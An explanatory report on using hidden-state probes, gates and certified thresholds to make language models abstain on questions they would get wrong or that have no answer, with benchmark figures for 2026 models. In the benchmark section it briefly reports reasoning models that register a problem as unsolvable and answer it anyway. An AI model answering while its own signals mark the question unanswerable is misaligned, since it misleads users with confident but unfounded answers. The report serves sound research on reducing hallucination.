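# Using a language model's internal uncertainty signals to make it abstain

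## What abstention is and how a model decides to answer

In work on language models, abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". This report covers cases where the model abstains because it lacks the knowledge or because the question has no valid answer. It does not cover chatbots refusing requests because an answer might do harm.

Language models need this restraint because they first learn to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. A sentence that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" almost always goes on to name a sport, so the model names one, whether or not its training text ever mentioned a Michael Batkin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave that opening to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, and the model answered "pickleball". Later training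 turns the predictor into an assistant and teaches it to refrain from guessing. When the researchers asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and named no sport.

Models learn that lesson only partly. They still invent answers, often when their internal computations show signs that the answer is unreliable. Researchers have been trying to use those signs to make models abstain without withholding too many good answers.

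### Questions that call for abstention

Models sometimes answer a question wrongly even though it has a correct answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. "I don't know" would have served the user better than this wrong answer.

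Other questions have no determinate answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't stated, so a model can't work it out however much pharmacology it knows. A sensible reply asks how much the dog weighs.

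Some questions have a false premise, such as "Why is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon?" The wall isn't visible from there, so any explanation will be wrong. The useful reply is to point out the false premise, which also counts as abstention because the model doesn't give the explanation the user asked for.

The Karpathy question raises a problem of correctness, which is whether the answer the model gives, or would give, is right. The dog's dose and Great Wall questions raise a problem of answerability, which is whether a question has a determinate answer, given its premises and any accompanying text. Correctness varies from model to model, whereas no model can answer the dog's dose question. Researchers use the term "knowledge boundary" for the line between the questions a model can answer reliably and those it cannot. A model that recalled authors better would have the Karpathy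 question within its boundary.

### Hidden states, probes and gates

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state or activation, for each token. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

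The last token of the question is a natural place to look for signs of uncertainty, because the model has processed the whole question by then but hasn't started its answer.

A probe is a small classifier that does the looking. It is usually a logistic regression, which takes a hidden state **h** and computes

score = σ(**w** · **h** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here **w** is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, adds the constant b, and uses the function σ to convert the total to a score between 0 and 1. For a toy hidden state (2, −1) with weights (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. If the probe predicts correctness and its scores match real frequencies, the answer has about an 82% chance of being right.

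To train a probe, researchers run the model on many questions, store the hidden states and label each question with the property they want to detect. They then adjust **w** and b to fit the scores to the labels, leaving the language model unchanged. An even simpler method uses the difference-in-means direction, which is the average hidden state over one class of questions minus the average over the other. The score of a new hidden state is how far it lies along that direction.

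A probe trained on right and wrong answers predicts correctness, while one trained on answerable and unanswerable questions predicts answerability, and neither can reliably substitute for the other. Wagner (2026) found in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* that an answerability score barely separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but the model may not use it.

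A probe does not change the model's answers on its own, but a gate can use the probe's score to do so. A gate is a rule outside the model's text generation that blocks, allows or reroutes an answer when a score crosses a threshold. The simplest gate shows the answer if the probe's score is above, say, 0.5 and otherwise prints "I don't know".

Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gave three right answers and two wrong ones. That makes six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and if the right answer scores higher in five of them, the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, which makes it useful for comparing probes but a poor guide to how a particular gate will affect a particular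 set of users.

### What a gate costs

That requires counting answers. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and a gate withholds 300 of its answers, 240 of them wrong.

| | Shown | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers, here 700 of 1,000, or 70%. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, here 160 of 700, or 22.9%, compared with 40% without the gate. Over-abstention is abstaining on questions that the model would have answered correctly. The gate did this on 60 of 600 such questions, or 10%, so its correct-answer coverage, the share of correct answers that it let through, is 90%.

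This gate works fairly well. Withholding 300 answers at random would have lost 180 right ones and left the risk at 40%. Whether the gate is worth the loss of 60 right answers depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer minus one and an abstention zero, the gate raises the total from 200 to 380. If wrong answers carried no penalty, the gate would only lower the total.

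Raising the threshold on nearly any score that beats chance can lower risk further, because the model answers fewer questions. Risk should therefore be reported with coverage, and a fair comparison sets both methods to answer the same share of questions, which is called matched coverage. Studies of unanswerable questions often measure over-abstention by counting abstentions on all answerable questions, including those the model would have got wrong, so their figures are not comparable with the 10% above.

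### How the answer decision comes about

The answer decision is the model's own choice between answering and abstaining, as expressed in the text it generates. It need not be a separate step. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and once a reply has opened with "I apologize", the rest of the apology tends to follow. Lindsey and colleagues therefore asked what made the apology's first token likely in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

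The researchers worked with an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features replace the original neurons. A feature is a unit that is inactive on most inputs and often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas or a medical condition. The researchers traced the connections between active features to form a hypothesis about what produced a given token. They then tested it in the original model by raising or lowering the activity of features and observing how the output changed.

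On the Batkin question, sports features raise the probability of naming a sport, while a second group, which the researchers label "can't answer", raises the probability of an apology. The second group has the stronger effect, so the model apologizes. The "can't answer" features get input from features that fire on chat prompts in general, which makes declining the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. If the question is about Michael Jordan instead, features for known entities and known answers become active and suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

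The interventions mostly support this. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words like "Underspecified".

The same circuit may explain the Karpathy mistake. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active on that question, more weakly than for Jordan but enough to suppress the default refusal. Strongly suppressing these features reactivated the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model refuse. The model declined without intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who contributed to the paper. The signal that overrides the default therefore seems to track whether a name is familiar. Familiarity is a rough indicator of whether the model has the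 fact, and it fails when a question about a well-known person asks for a detail the model never learned. The circuit would probably offer little protection when the missing information is the dog's weight, since dogs and prednisone are both familiar.

This account rests on a handful of prompts in one model from 2024. The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and one of them, turning on the unfamiliar-name features, did not make the model refuse the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have captured only part of the mechanism, and they report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. Still, the account agrees with earlier work that used sparse autoencoders, which are trained dictionaries that break a hidden state into many sparsely active directions. That work found directions for known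 and unknown entities that could make a chat model refuse questions about familiar entities or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The directions came from the base model, before chat training, which suggests that chat training repurposed an existing familiarity signal.

### When the decision ignores the signal

A small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows that a model can answer questions even when a probe on its hidden states can identify them as unanswerable. The questions came from SelfAware, a set of 3,369 questions of which 1,031 have no answer because, for example, they are subjective, hypothetical or about the future. A probe on layer 15 told answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 97.4%, where chance is 50%. The model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

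It also abstained on about 27% of the answerable ones. Its refusals, then, bore almost no relation to whether the question had an answer.

Along the difference-in-means direction for answerability in the model's hidden states, where lower values mean less answerable, the unanswerable questions that the model answered averaged −1.82, and those on which it abstained averaged −1.47. The gap is small compared with the spread within each group, but the order would have been reversed if the model had abstained whenever the signal of unanswerability was strong enough and answered only the borderline cases.

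Several limitations weaken this result. A 3-billion-parameter model decided which replies counted as abstentions, a person checked 15 examples, and nobody intervened on the hidden states to test what the signal causes. SelfAware's two kinds of question also come from different sources, and Wagner found that a classifier using only the words of the question reaches an AUROC of 0.87, so some of the probe's success may come from the style of the questions. Even so, the hidden states contained information that would have supported far better abstention, and the model's replies did not reflect it.

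### How often current models abstain

The strongest models of late 2026 are much larger than these and know far more, but it is less clear whether they abstain when they don't know the answer. Current figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, with hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. As in the tally above, a right answer adds to the score, a wrong one subtracts from it, and an abstention counts as zero. Scores range from −100 to 100. The firm also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct.

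At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46, although it had the highest accuracy of any model, 68%. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and abstained or gave partial answers on about 10%, so its hallucination rate was roughly 70%. They also imply that Carbon answered about 59% correctly and just under 5% wrongly, and abstained or gave partial answers on about 37%. Not counting partial answers, Fable 5.1 had a coverage of about 90% at a risk of 24%, and Carbon had a coverage of about 63% at a risk of 7%.

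That does not establish that Carbon is better at identifying questions it would get wrong. It answers far less, and Fable 5.1 might do as well if it answered only its safest 63%. The test also doesn't record what a model would have answered if it hadn't abstained, so it can't detect over-abstention. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, which at least shows that a current model can give very few wrong answers.

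Scores have risen quickly. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025) found even the best models only slightly above zero, on an earlier and somewhat easier version of the test. At least at Anthropic, models have improved more in knowledge than in abstaining when they don't know. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 through accuracy rather than few hallucinations. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 answers more often when uncertain than its predecessor did, and that its hallucination rate is 14 points higher, at 50%. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its less restricted twin Mythos 5.1, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones, with little change in the net score.

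All of this concerns questions that have an answer. AbstentionBench tests unanswerable ones, like those about the dog's dose and the Great Wall. It has more than 35,000 of them across 20 datasets, but its published results cover older models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often a model abstained when it should have, counting caveats and partial replies as abstention. The share ranged from nearly all on a set of questions with no known answer to almost none on one set of medical questions. The judge that sorted replies into abstentions and answers agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models deserve little weight. Going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped noticeably. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse,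 by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes reasoning models that register a problem as unsolvable and answer it anyway.

Developers can intervene at three points to improve a model's abstention. They can add a gate outside the model that uses a probe's score to override the answer, which leaves the model unchanged. They can change the activations by adding a steering vector to the hidden states during a run, to shift the model's own text toward "I don't know". Suppressing the known-answer features on the Karpathy question was an intervention of this general kind. They can also change the weights through abstention training (fine-tuning or reinforcement learning), which can alter how the model responds to its internal signals, so nothing extra has to run alongside it.

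## Withholding answers that a probe predicts are wrong

To withhold answers that a correctness probe predicts are wrong, an operator needs a set of questions with known answers and access to the model's hidden states.

### Building the gate

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) built such gates for four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They took 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options). Each model answered every question, and a language model judge labelled each answer right or wrong. The researchers also recorded the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. For each model and set, they used 700 questions to fit a logistic regression probe that predicts the label from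 the hidden state, 150 to choose a threshold and the remaining 150 to test the gate.

The threshold depends on the target risk, which is the share of shown answers that the operator will accept being wrong. For a target of 10%, the rule takes the most permissive threshold at which no more than 10% of the answers shown on the 150 calibration questions are wrong. The gate then applies that threshold to new questions. The calibration questions must be separate from the training questions, because a probe with thousands of weights can come close to memorising 700 training examples and will perform better on them than on new questions.

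A sample of 150 questions is too small to set a strict threshold reliably. With a 5% error target and 60 answers shown, the rule allows three wrong answers, and a single unlucky answer can move the threshold. Over targets from 5% to 30%, the gates' actual risk missed the target by an average of about 6 percentage points on TriviaQA and 21 on BioASQ, partly because the measure penalises a gate that finds no acceptable threshold and shows nothing. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a more cautious rule, which computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold and accepts only thresholds whose bound is within the target, but shows fewer answers as a result.

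### Before the answer or after it

Phillips and colleagues' probe uses the hidden state before the model generates any text, so withholding an answer takes almost no computation. But the score depends only on the question. If the model generates "1809" on one run and "1819" on the next, both answers get the same score. The probe can only predict whether the model tends to answer similar questions correctly.

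That forecast is often decent. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with a difference-in-means direction:

score(**h**) = (**h** − **μ**) · **w** / ‖**w**‖

Here **w** is that direction, pointing from wrong answers to right ones, and **μ** is the midpoint between the two class averages. A positive score means the question lies on the right-answer side of the midpoint. On TriviaQA the AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.83, but the same direction was nearly useless on school mathematics problems. Just 160 labelled questions gave a usable direction, and 2,560 did as well as the full 48,540. When a model answered "I don't know" on its own, the question usually had a very low score.

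A probe that runs after the answer has more information, but the model must first generate the full answer. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) fitted such a probe to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using the hidden state at the last token of the combined question and answer. The questions came almost entirely from SQuAD, where a supplied passage contains the answer. The model answered 81% correctly, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.88.

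They then compared how many answers a gate could show at a required accuracy when it used the probe and when it used the average log-probability the model gave to its answer's tokens. The table's shares of right answers withheld follow from their coverage figures and the 81% accuracy.

| Required accuracy | Probe: coverage | Probe: right answers withheld | Token probability: coverage | Token probability: right answers withheld |
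|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5% | 5% | 71.8% | 20% |
| 95% | 62.1% | 27% | 15.4% | 82% |
| 97% | 38.2% | 54% | 8.4% | 90% |

The probe does far better than token probability at strict settings, but raising accuracy from 90% to 97% with the probe still means withholding more than half of the right answers instead of one in twenty. Token probability's AUROC of 0.80 does not reflect how badly it does at 95% accuracy, where performance depends on keeping wrong answers out of the very top of the ranking.

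The probe's threshold for 95% accuracy was only 0.53. Its scores were too low to be read as probabilities, partly because training had given right answers less weight than wrong ones. An operator who treated the scores as probabilities and set the threshold at 0.95 would have withheld far too many answers. Alves and Vermeersch could correct this by rescaling the scores, which leaves their order unchanged.

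These results come mostly from questions that include a passage, and answers based on a passage are easier to check than answers recalled from memory. On the 164 validation questions from TruthfulQA, which have no passage and play on common misconceptions, the probe's AUROC was only 0.62. A threshold is also reliable only for questions like those used to choose it. On six other question sets, all with passages, coverage at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7%, even with a new threshold chosen on those sets.

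### Which layer, and which token

Probes work poorly on early layers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the signal grew with depth and levelled off around the middle of the network. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, trained probes at every layer of small Llama and Mistral models. The best probe was always at an intermediate layer, but the exact layer varied a good deal with the model and the questions. They guess that the middle layers hold more of the meaning, while the last ones hold more about the wording of the next token. Alves and Vermeersch used only the final layer, so a different layer might have given them better results.

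The obvious way to choose a layer is to fit a probe at each one and keep the probe that does best on held-out questions, as Phillips and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues propose a method of choosing that needs no labels. They estimate the intrinsic dimension of each layer's hidden states, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, and pick the layer at the first lasting peak. For question answering, this barely beat choosing by validation loss, with an average AUROC of 0.725 either way on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It helped more on summaries, by 2 points on that model and 6 on Mistral 7B.

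The last token can be a poor choice for a probe that runs after the answer, because some models keep generating text after they have answered. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct began with "No" and ended with "So the answer is yes". Wang and colleagues found that using the hidden state at the end of the first sentence improved every detection method they tried. The gain was much larger for this Llama model than for Mistral 7B, which usually stops after one sentence.

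### What the probe adds to cheaper signals

A good AUROC doesn't by itself justify extracting hidden states, because hard questions are often recognizable from their text, and a probe may be detecting only that. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that prompt length alone predicted success better than chance on 444 programming tasks, so the researchers removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states before fitting a probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved the prediction of correctness over prompt features by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise.

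Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues similarly compared their probe with a classifier whose only input was a separate model's numerical summary of the question. The classifier beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six language models, but the probe usually won on other sets of factual questions. This suggests that the classifier had learned which kinds of trivia are hard, while the probe had found something less tied to the dataset. Asking the models to state their confidence did worse than both on trivia, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.64.

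The study that most carefully separates difficulty from other factors is Kirin's (2026) *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. It tested Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times on each token instead of once. In synthetic logic puzzles, the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. One probe used hidden states from three layers on all four loops, averaged over the text up to the final-answer line, together with surface features such as the answer's length and token probabilities. The probe was tested on 614 held-out answers, showing only the 70% it ranked most likely to be right. Of those shown, 92.6% were right, compared with 88.4% when the ranking used surface features alone. This reduced the number of wrong answers from 50 to about 32 among the 430 shown.

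Some of this result probably reflects checking rather than forecasting, since more than half of the answers in an audited set stated the correct conclusion before the final-answer line. Kirin therefore trained another probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. It reached an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token probabilities. On 1,164 new and mostly harder puzzles, hidden states alone reached 0.683, but token probabilities combined with simple facts about the puzzle, such as the number of rules, reached 0.681. Differences in difficulty are therefore a serious alternative explanation for how well the probe separates right from wrong answers across questions.

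Puzzle difficulty can't fully explain the probe's predictions. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. But a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did so 75% of the time, so much of the information was in the visible text.

Agreement among samples is the hardest baseline for a probe to beat. Kirin had the model answer each puzzle four times and built a baseline from how many of the finished answers agreed, how long they were, how probable their tokens were, and facts about the puzzle. Adding the 48-token probe to this baseline made no measurable difference to abstention. The risk averaged over all coverage levels rose by 0.0004 on school mathematics and fell by 0.0004 on the puzzles. When all the other usable samples agreed with a puzzle answer, only 36 of 1,855 answers were wrong, which left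 very few errors for a probe to catch. The early probe's advantage is speed, because its score is ready 48 tokens into a single answer.

Phillips and colleagues put the same question to semantic entropy, a more refined measure of agreement. The model answers a question ten times, a second model groups the answers by meaning, and the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Eight answers of "Paris" and two of "Lyon" give 0.50, and ten of "Paris" give 0. The weakness is easy to see. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also gets 0. Qwen3 4B did this often on TriviaQA, and the correctness probe spread those questions over a range of scores, often giving the wrong answers a higher risk.

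The researchers combined the two signals in a logistic regression with two inputs and report that the combination generally beats entropy-based scores alone. That is clearly true of the cheapest such score, the average token log-probability. Against semantic entropy the record is mixed:

| AUROC on TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
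| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Across the three question sets, adding the probe raised the AUROC in five of twelve cases and lowered it in seven, most steeply for Ministral on MedicalQA, from 0.772 to 0.628. Most of the differences are small for test sets of 150 questions. One possible reason for the losses is that Phillips and colleagues fitted the combination on the same 700 questions as the probe. The probe looks more accurate on those questions than it would on new ones, so the combination may give it too much weight. An operator who can generate ten extra answers per question should test whether the probe helps before adding it, while the probe is a good substitute for operators who can't generate them.

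In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) try to extract more information from a single run by tracking the computation across layers. In each layer, a component called the MLP adds a vector **m** to the hidden state. The partial sums of these vectors trace a path, which the researchers describe with eleven geometric features per layer. One feature is the distance between the path's start and end, divided by the path's length. For example, steps of (3, 0) and (0, 4) have a total length of 7 but end 5 from the start, so the ratio is about 0.71. A straight path gives 1, and steps that cancel each other push the ratio toward 0. A sparse logistic regression combines these features with the probability of the model's chosen option.

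Eusebi and colleagues tested nine models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In 41 of 45 cases, the estimator gave a lower average risk over all coverage levels than the option's probability alone. The gains were largest where the probability was least informative. On a broad set of exam questions, for example, the average risk for Llama 3.2 3B fell from 50.5% to 28.7%. It's less clear that the path itself matters, because a larger probe on the raw hidden states did better in 21 of the 45 cases, sometimes by a wide margin. The path features are easier to interpret, but the researchers had to fit the estimator separately for each model and task, and it works only where the answer is a single choice from a list.

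A probe can also beat output probabilities in diffusion language models, which start from masked or noisy text and refine many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested such a model on 400 deliberately corrupted mathematics problems. A gate with a frozen probe showed half the answers, and 50.5% of those shown were right, compared with 42.5% for a gate based on the model's own confidence and 37.2% with no gate.

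### Acting only on confident predictions

A gate doesn't have to act on every score. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) built an early-warning system that intervenes only when its probe is confident and otherwise lets the model continue. Unlike the probes above, theirs predicts what the model will do, such as whether it will abstain after reasoning about a question. It makes this prediction from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

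Conformal calibration sets how confident the probe must be before the system acts on its predictions. It measures the probe's accuracy at different confidence levels on examples the probe has not trained on. Suppose the operator wants predictions to be right 90% of the time. Among 200 held-out questions, the probe makes 100 predictions with confidence above 0.8, and 85 are right, which is too few. It makes 60 with confidence above 0.9, and 55 of those, or 92%, are right. If no lower cutoff reaches 90%, the system uses 0.9 and ignores every prediction below it. If no cutoff reaches 90%, the system never acts on the probe's predictions.

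Ashok and May call this a provable guarantee, which is too strong. Standard conformal prediction guarantees how often a set of candidate labels will contain the right one across all questions, not how accurate the predictions that pass a cutoff will be. Guaranteeing that accuracy would take something like the confidence bound described earlier. Both approaches assume that new questions resemble the calibration ones.

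With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's confidence met the cutoff on over 44% of the questions in SelfAware and over 15% in KnownUnknown, another mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. More than 90% of these confident predictions matched what the model went on to do. When the probe confidently predicts that the model will abstain, the system can therefore return "I don't know" immediately, without generating a paragraph of reasoning first. The probe can't improve the model's decisions about when to abstain, because even a perfect prediction of those decisions would reproduce the model's mistakes.

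When Ashok and May trained the probe to predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions instead, its accuracy was close to chance. This may differ from the results above because their model wrote an explanation before choosing an option. In the studies by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues and by Eusebi and colleagues, the models answered straight away, so the last token of the prompt was much closer to the answer. Ashok and May also found that their probes did worse when the model's output was longer.

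### What a gate cannot do

However accurate the probe is, a gate can only withhold answers. If the model gets 60% of questions right, a perfect gate shows those answers and withholds the rest, while any real gate withholds some right answers or shows some wrong ones. Abstention training can also change the answers, and *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) attributes most of the training's apparent advantage to better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

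A system that samples several answers can use the probe's score to choose among them, which may replace a wrong answer with a right one. Kirin tested this on 39 puzzles where the four samples included both right and wrong answers. Choosing by the probe's score gave a right answer on 34 puzzles, where random choice would have given one on 23, but choosing by surface features gave one on 35.

The other limit is that a probe needs access to the model's activations. The model's developer and anyone running an open-weight model can read them, but a company that uses a closed model through an API usually gets only text and sometimes token probabilities. Alves and Vermeersch trained classifiers on the text of the passage, question and answer as a substitute for the probe. When the answers shown had to be 95% accurate, the best classifier could show 22.7% of answers, compared with 62.1% for the probe.

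## Blocking questions that a probe predicts cannot be answered

A correctness probe is poor at catching unanswerable questions like the one about the dog's dose, so a gate needs an answerability score to block them. Since a model can also get answerable questions wrong, the gate needs a rule for combining the correctness and answerability scores.

### Two failures behind one confidence score

A gate with a single confidence threshold can let through a wrong answer to an answerable question or an answer to a question that has no answer. Wagner tested whether one score can prevent both errors.

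The test used five open models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 3B, 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. Each model gave short answers to 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from SelfAware (120 of each for the 3B model). Wagner then sorted each model's questions into correct (answerable and answered correctly), wrong (answerable but answered incorrectly) and unanswerable. The models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right.

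For each question Wagner recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. There were also two measures of output confidence: the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first token. A trained probe would have an unfair advantage over a raw confidence score, so Wagner fitted the same kind of logistic regression to both sources, once to predict correctness and once to predict answerability. These are the AUROCs on held-out questions:

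| | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, predicting correctness | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Confidence, predicting answerability | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state, predicting correctness | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden state, predicting answerability | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

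Confidence predicts correctness fairly well in four of the five models, but it predicts answerability badly in all of them. The hidden state predicts answerability almost perfectly on this dataset. It predicts correctness poorly in the two smallest models and at least as well as confidence does in the other three.

The class averages help explain the pattern. On Gemma, in standardised units, confidence averaged 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. The answerability score averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 for the same three groups. Confidence is high when the model answers correctly and low otherwise, whether the model lacks the knowledge or the question is faulty. The answerability score is high for answerable questions, including those the model gets wrong.

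A strict enough confidence threshold will block most unanswerable questions, but it will also block many right answers. When it does prevent a failure, an operator can't tell from the threshold which kind it was.

The answerability probe's training labels put correct and wrong answers in the same class, which alone might explain why it scores them alike. To check, Wagner trained a direction on only correct answers and unanswerable questions. It still placed wrong answers much closer to correct ones, and it separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98.

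The near-perfect figures overstate how well the probes detect unanswerable questions, because the wording of SelfAware's questions is itself a strong clue. A model's output can also help predict answerability if the model is asked directly. Wagner asked each model whether it could correctly answer the question and used the probability of "yes" as a score. That score predicted answerability with an AUROC of 0.88 on Gemma and 0.81 on Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 on the Qwen models.

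### False premises in real questions

CREPE offers a harder test, because all its questions come from the same source. People posted them to "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum, and about a quarter of them rest on a false premise. Wagner sampled 500 questions with a false premise and 500 without, and compared several ways of telling them apart:

| Signal | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
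| Output confidence, with a trained readout | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| The words of the question alone | 0.59 |
| Hidden state, logistic regression | 0.69–0.73 |
| Hidden state, difference-in-means direction | 0.74–0.78 |

The models' confidence is almost the same whether the premise is true or false. Asking them directly whether a question has a false premise doesn't help much either. Qwen2.5 7B's average probability that a question had no false premise was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for questions with a false premise.

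The hidden state does better than any of this, but falls far short of the 0.99 on SelfAware. The simple difference-in-means direction, which *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) had already used to detect unanswerable questions, beat logistic regression on every model. One likely reason is that logistic regression has to fit thousands of weights on only a few hundred questions.

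### Answering only when both scores pass

Wagner's policy answers a question only if

s_A ≥ τ_A and s_C ≥ τ_C,

where s_A is the answerability score, s_C is the confidence score, and τ_A and τ_C are their thresholds. Suppose both thresholds are 0.6. The dog's dose might get 0.1 for answerability and 0.8 for confidence, so the gate blocks it, although a threshold on confidence alone would have let it through. The Karpathy question might get 0.9 and 0.3, and the gate blocks that too. The answerability score comes from the prompt, so a question that fails on answerability never needs an answer generated at all.

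Wagner set a limit on each kind of failure. The gate may let the model answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions, and it may show at most 50% of the model's wrong answers. Within those limits, the goal is to show as many right answers as possible.

The 50% budget limits the share of wrong answers that the gate shows, not the share of shown answers that are wrong. Llama answered 42% of its answerable questions correctly. If the gate shows three quarters of those correct answers and half of the wrong ones, then out of 100 answerable questions the user sees about 32 correct answers and 29 wrong ones. This meets the budget, but nearly half of the answers shown are wrong.

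### What the certificate promises

Wagner split the questions into three groups so that lucky tuning could not make a gate look safe. Wagner used the tuning questions to train the scores and set the thresholds, which then stayed fixed. Wagner then measured how often the finished gate failed on the certification questions and how many right answers it let through on the test questions.

The certificate itself uses a Clopper–Pearson bound, which is one of the two kinds of bound in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. Suppose the gate answers k of the n unanswerable certification questions. The bound is the true rate p at which a result this good, k or fewer, would occur only 5% of the time:

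Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions from n. Software usually computes p as the 0.95 quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. This form appears in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), where the failures are attacks that a guardrail misses.

On Qwen2.5 3B, the gate answered 1 of 28 unanswerable questions, a rate of 3.6%. The equation becomes

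(1 − p)²⁸ + 28p(1 − p)²⁷ = 0.05,

and its solution is about 0.159, which misses the budget of 0.15. If the gate's true rate were exactly 15%, it would still answer no more than one of 28 such questions about 6% of the time, and the certificate allows only 5%. With no mistakes at all the bound would have been 0.10. On Qwen2.5 7B the gate also answered one unanswerable question, but out of 41, and the bound of 0.11 was well within the budget. The model and its probe may be no better. There were simply more questions to certify on.

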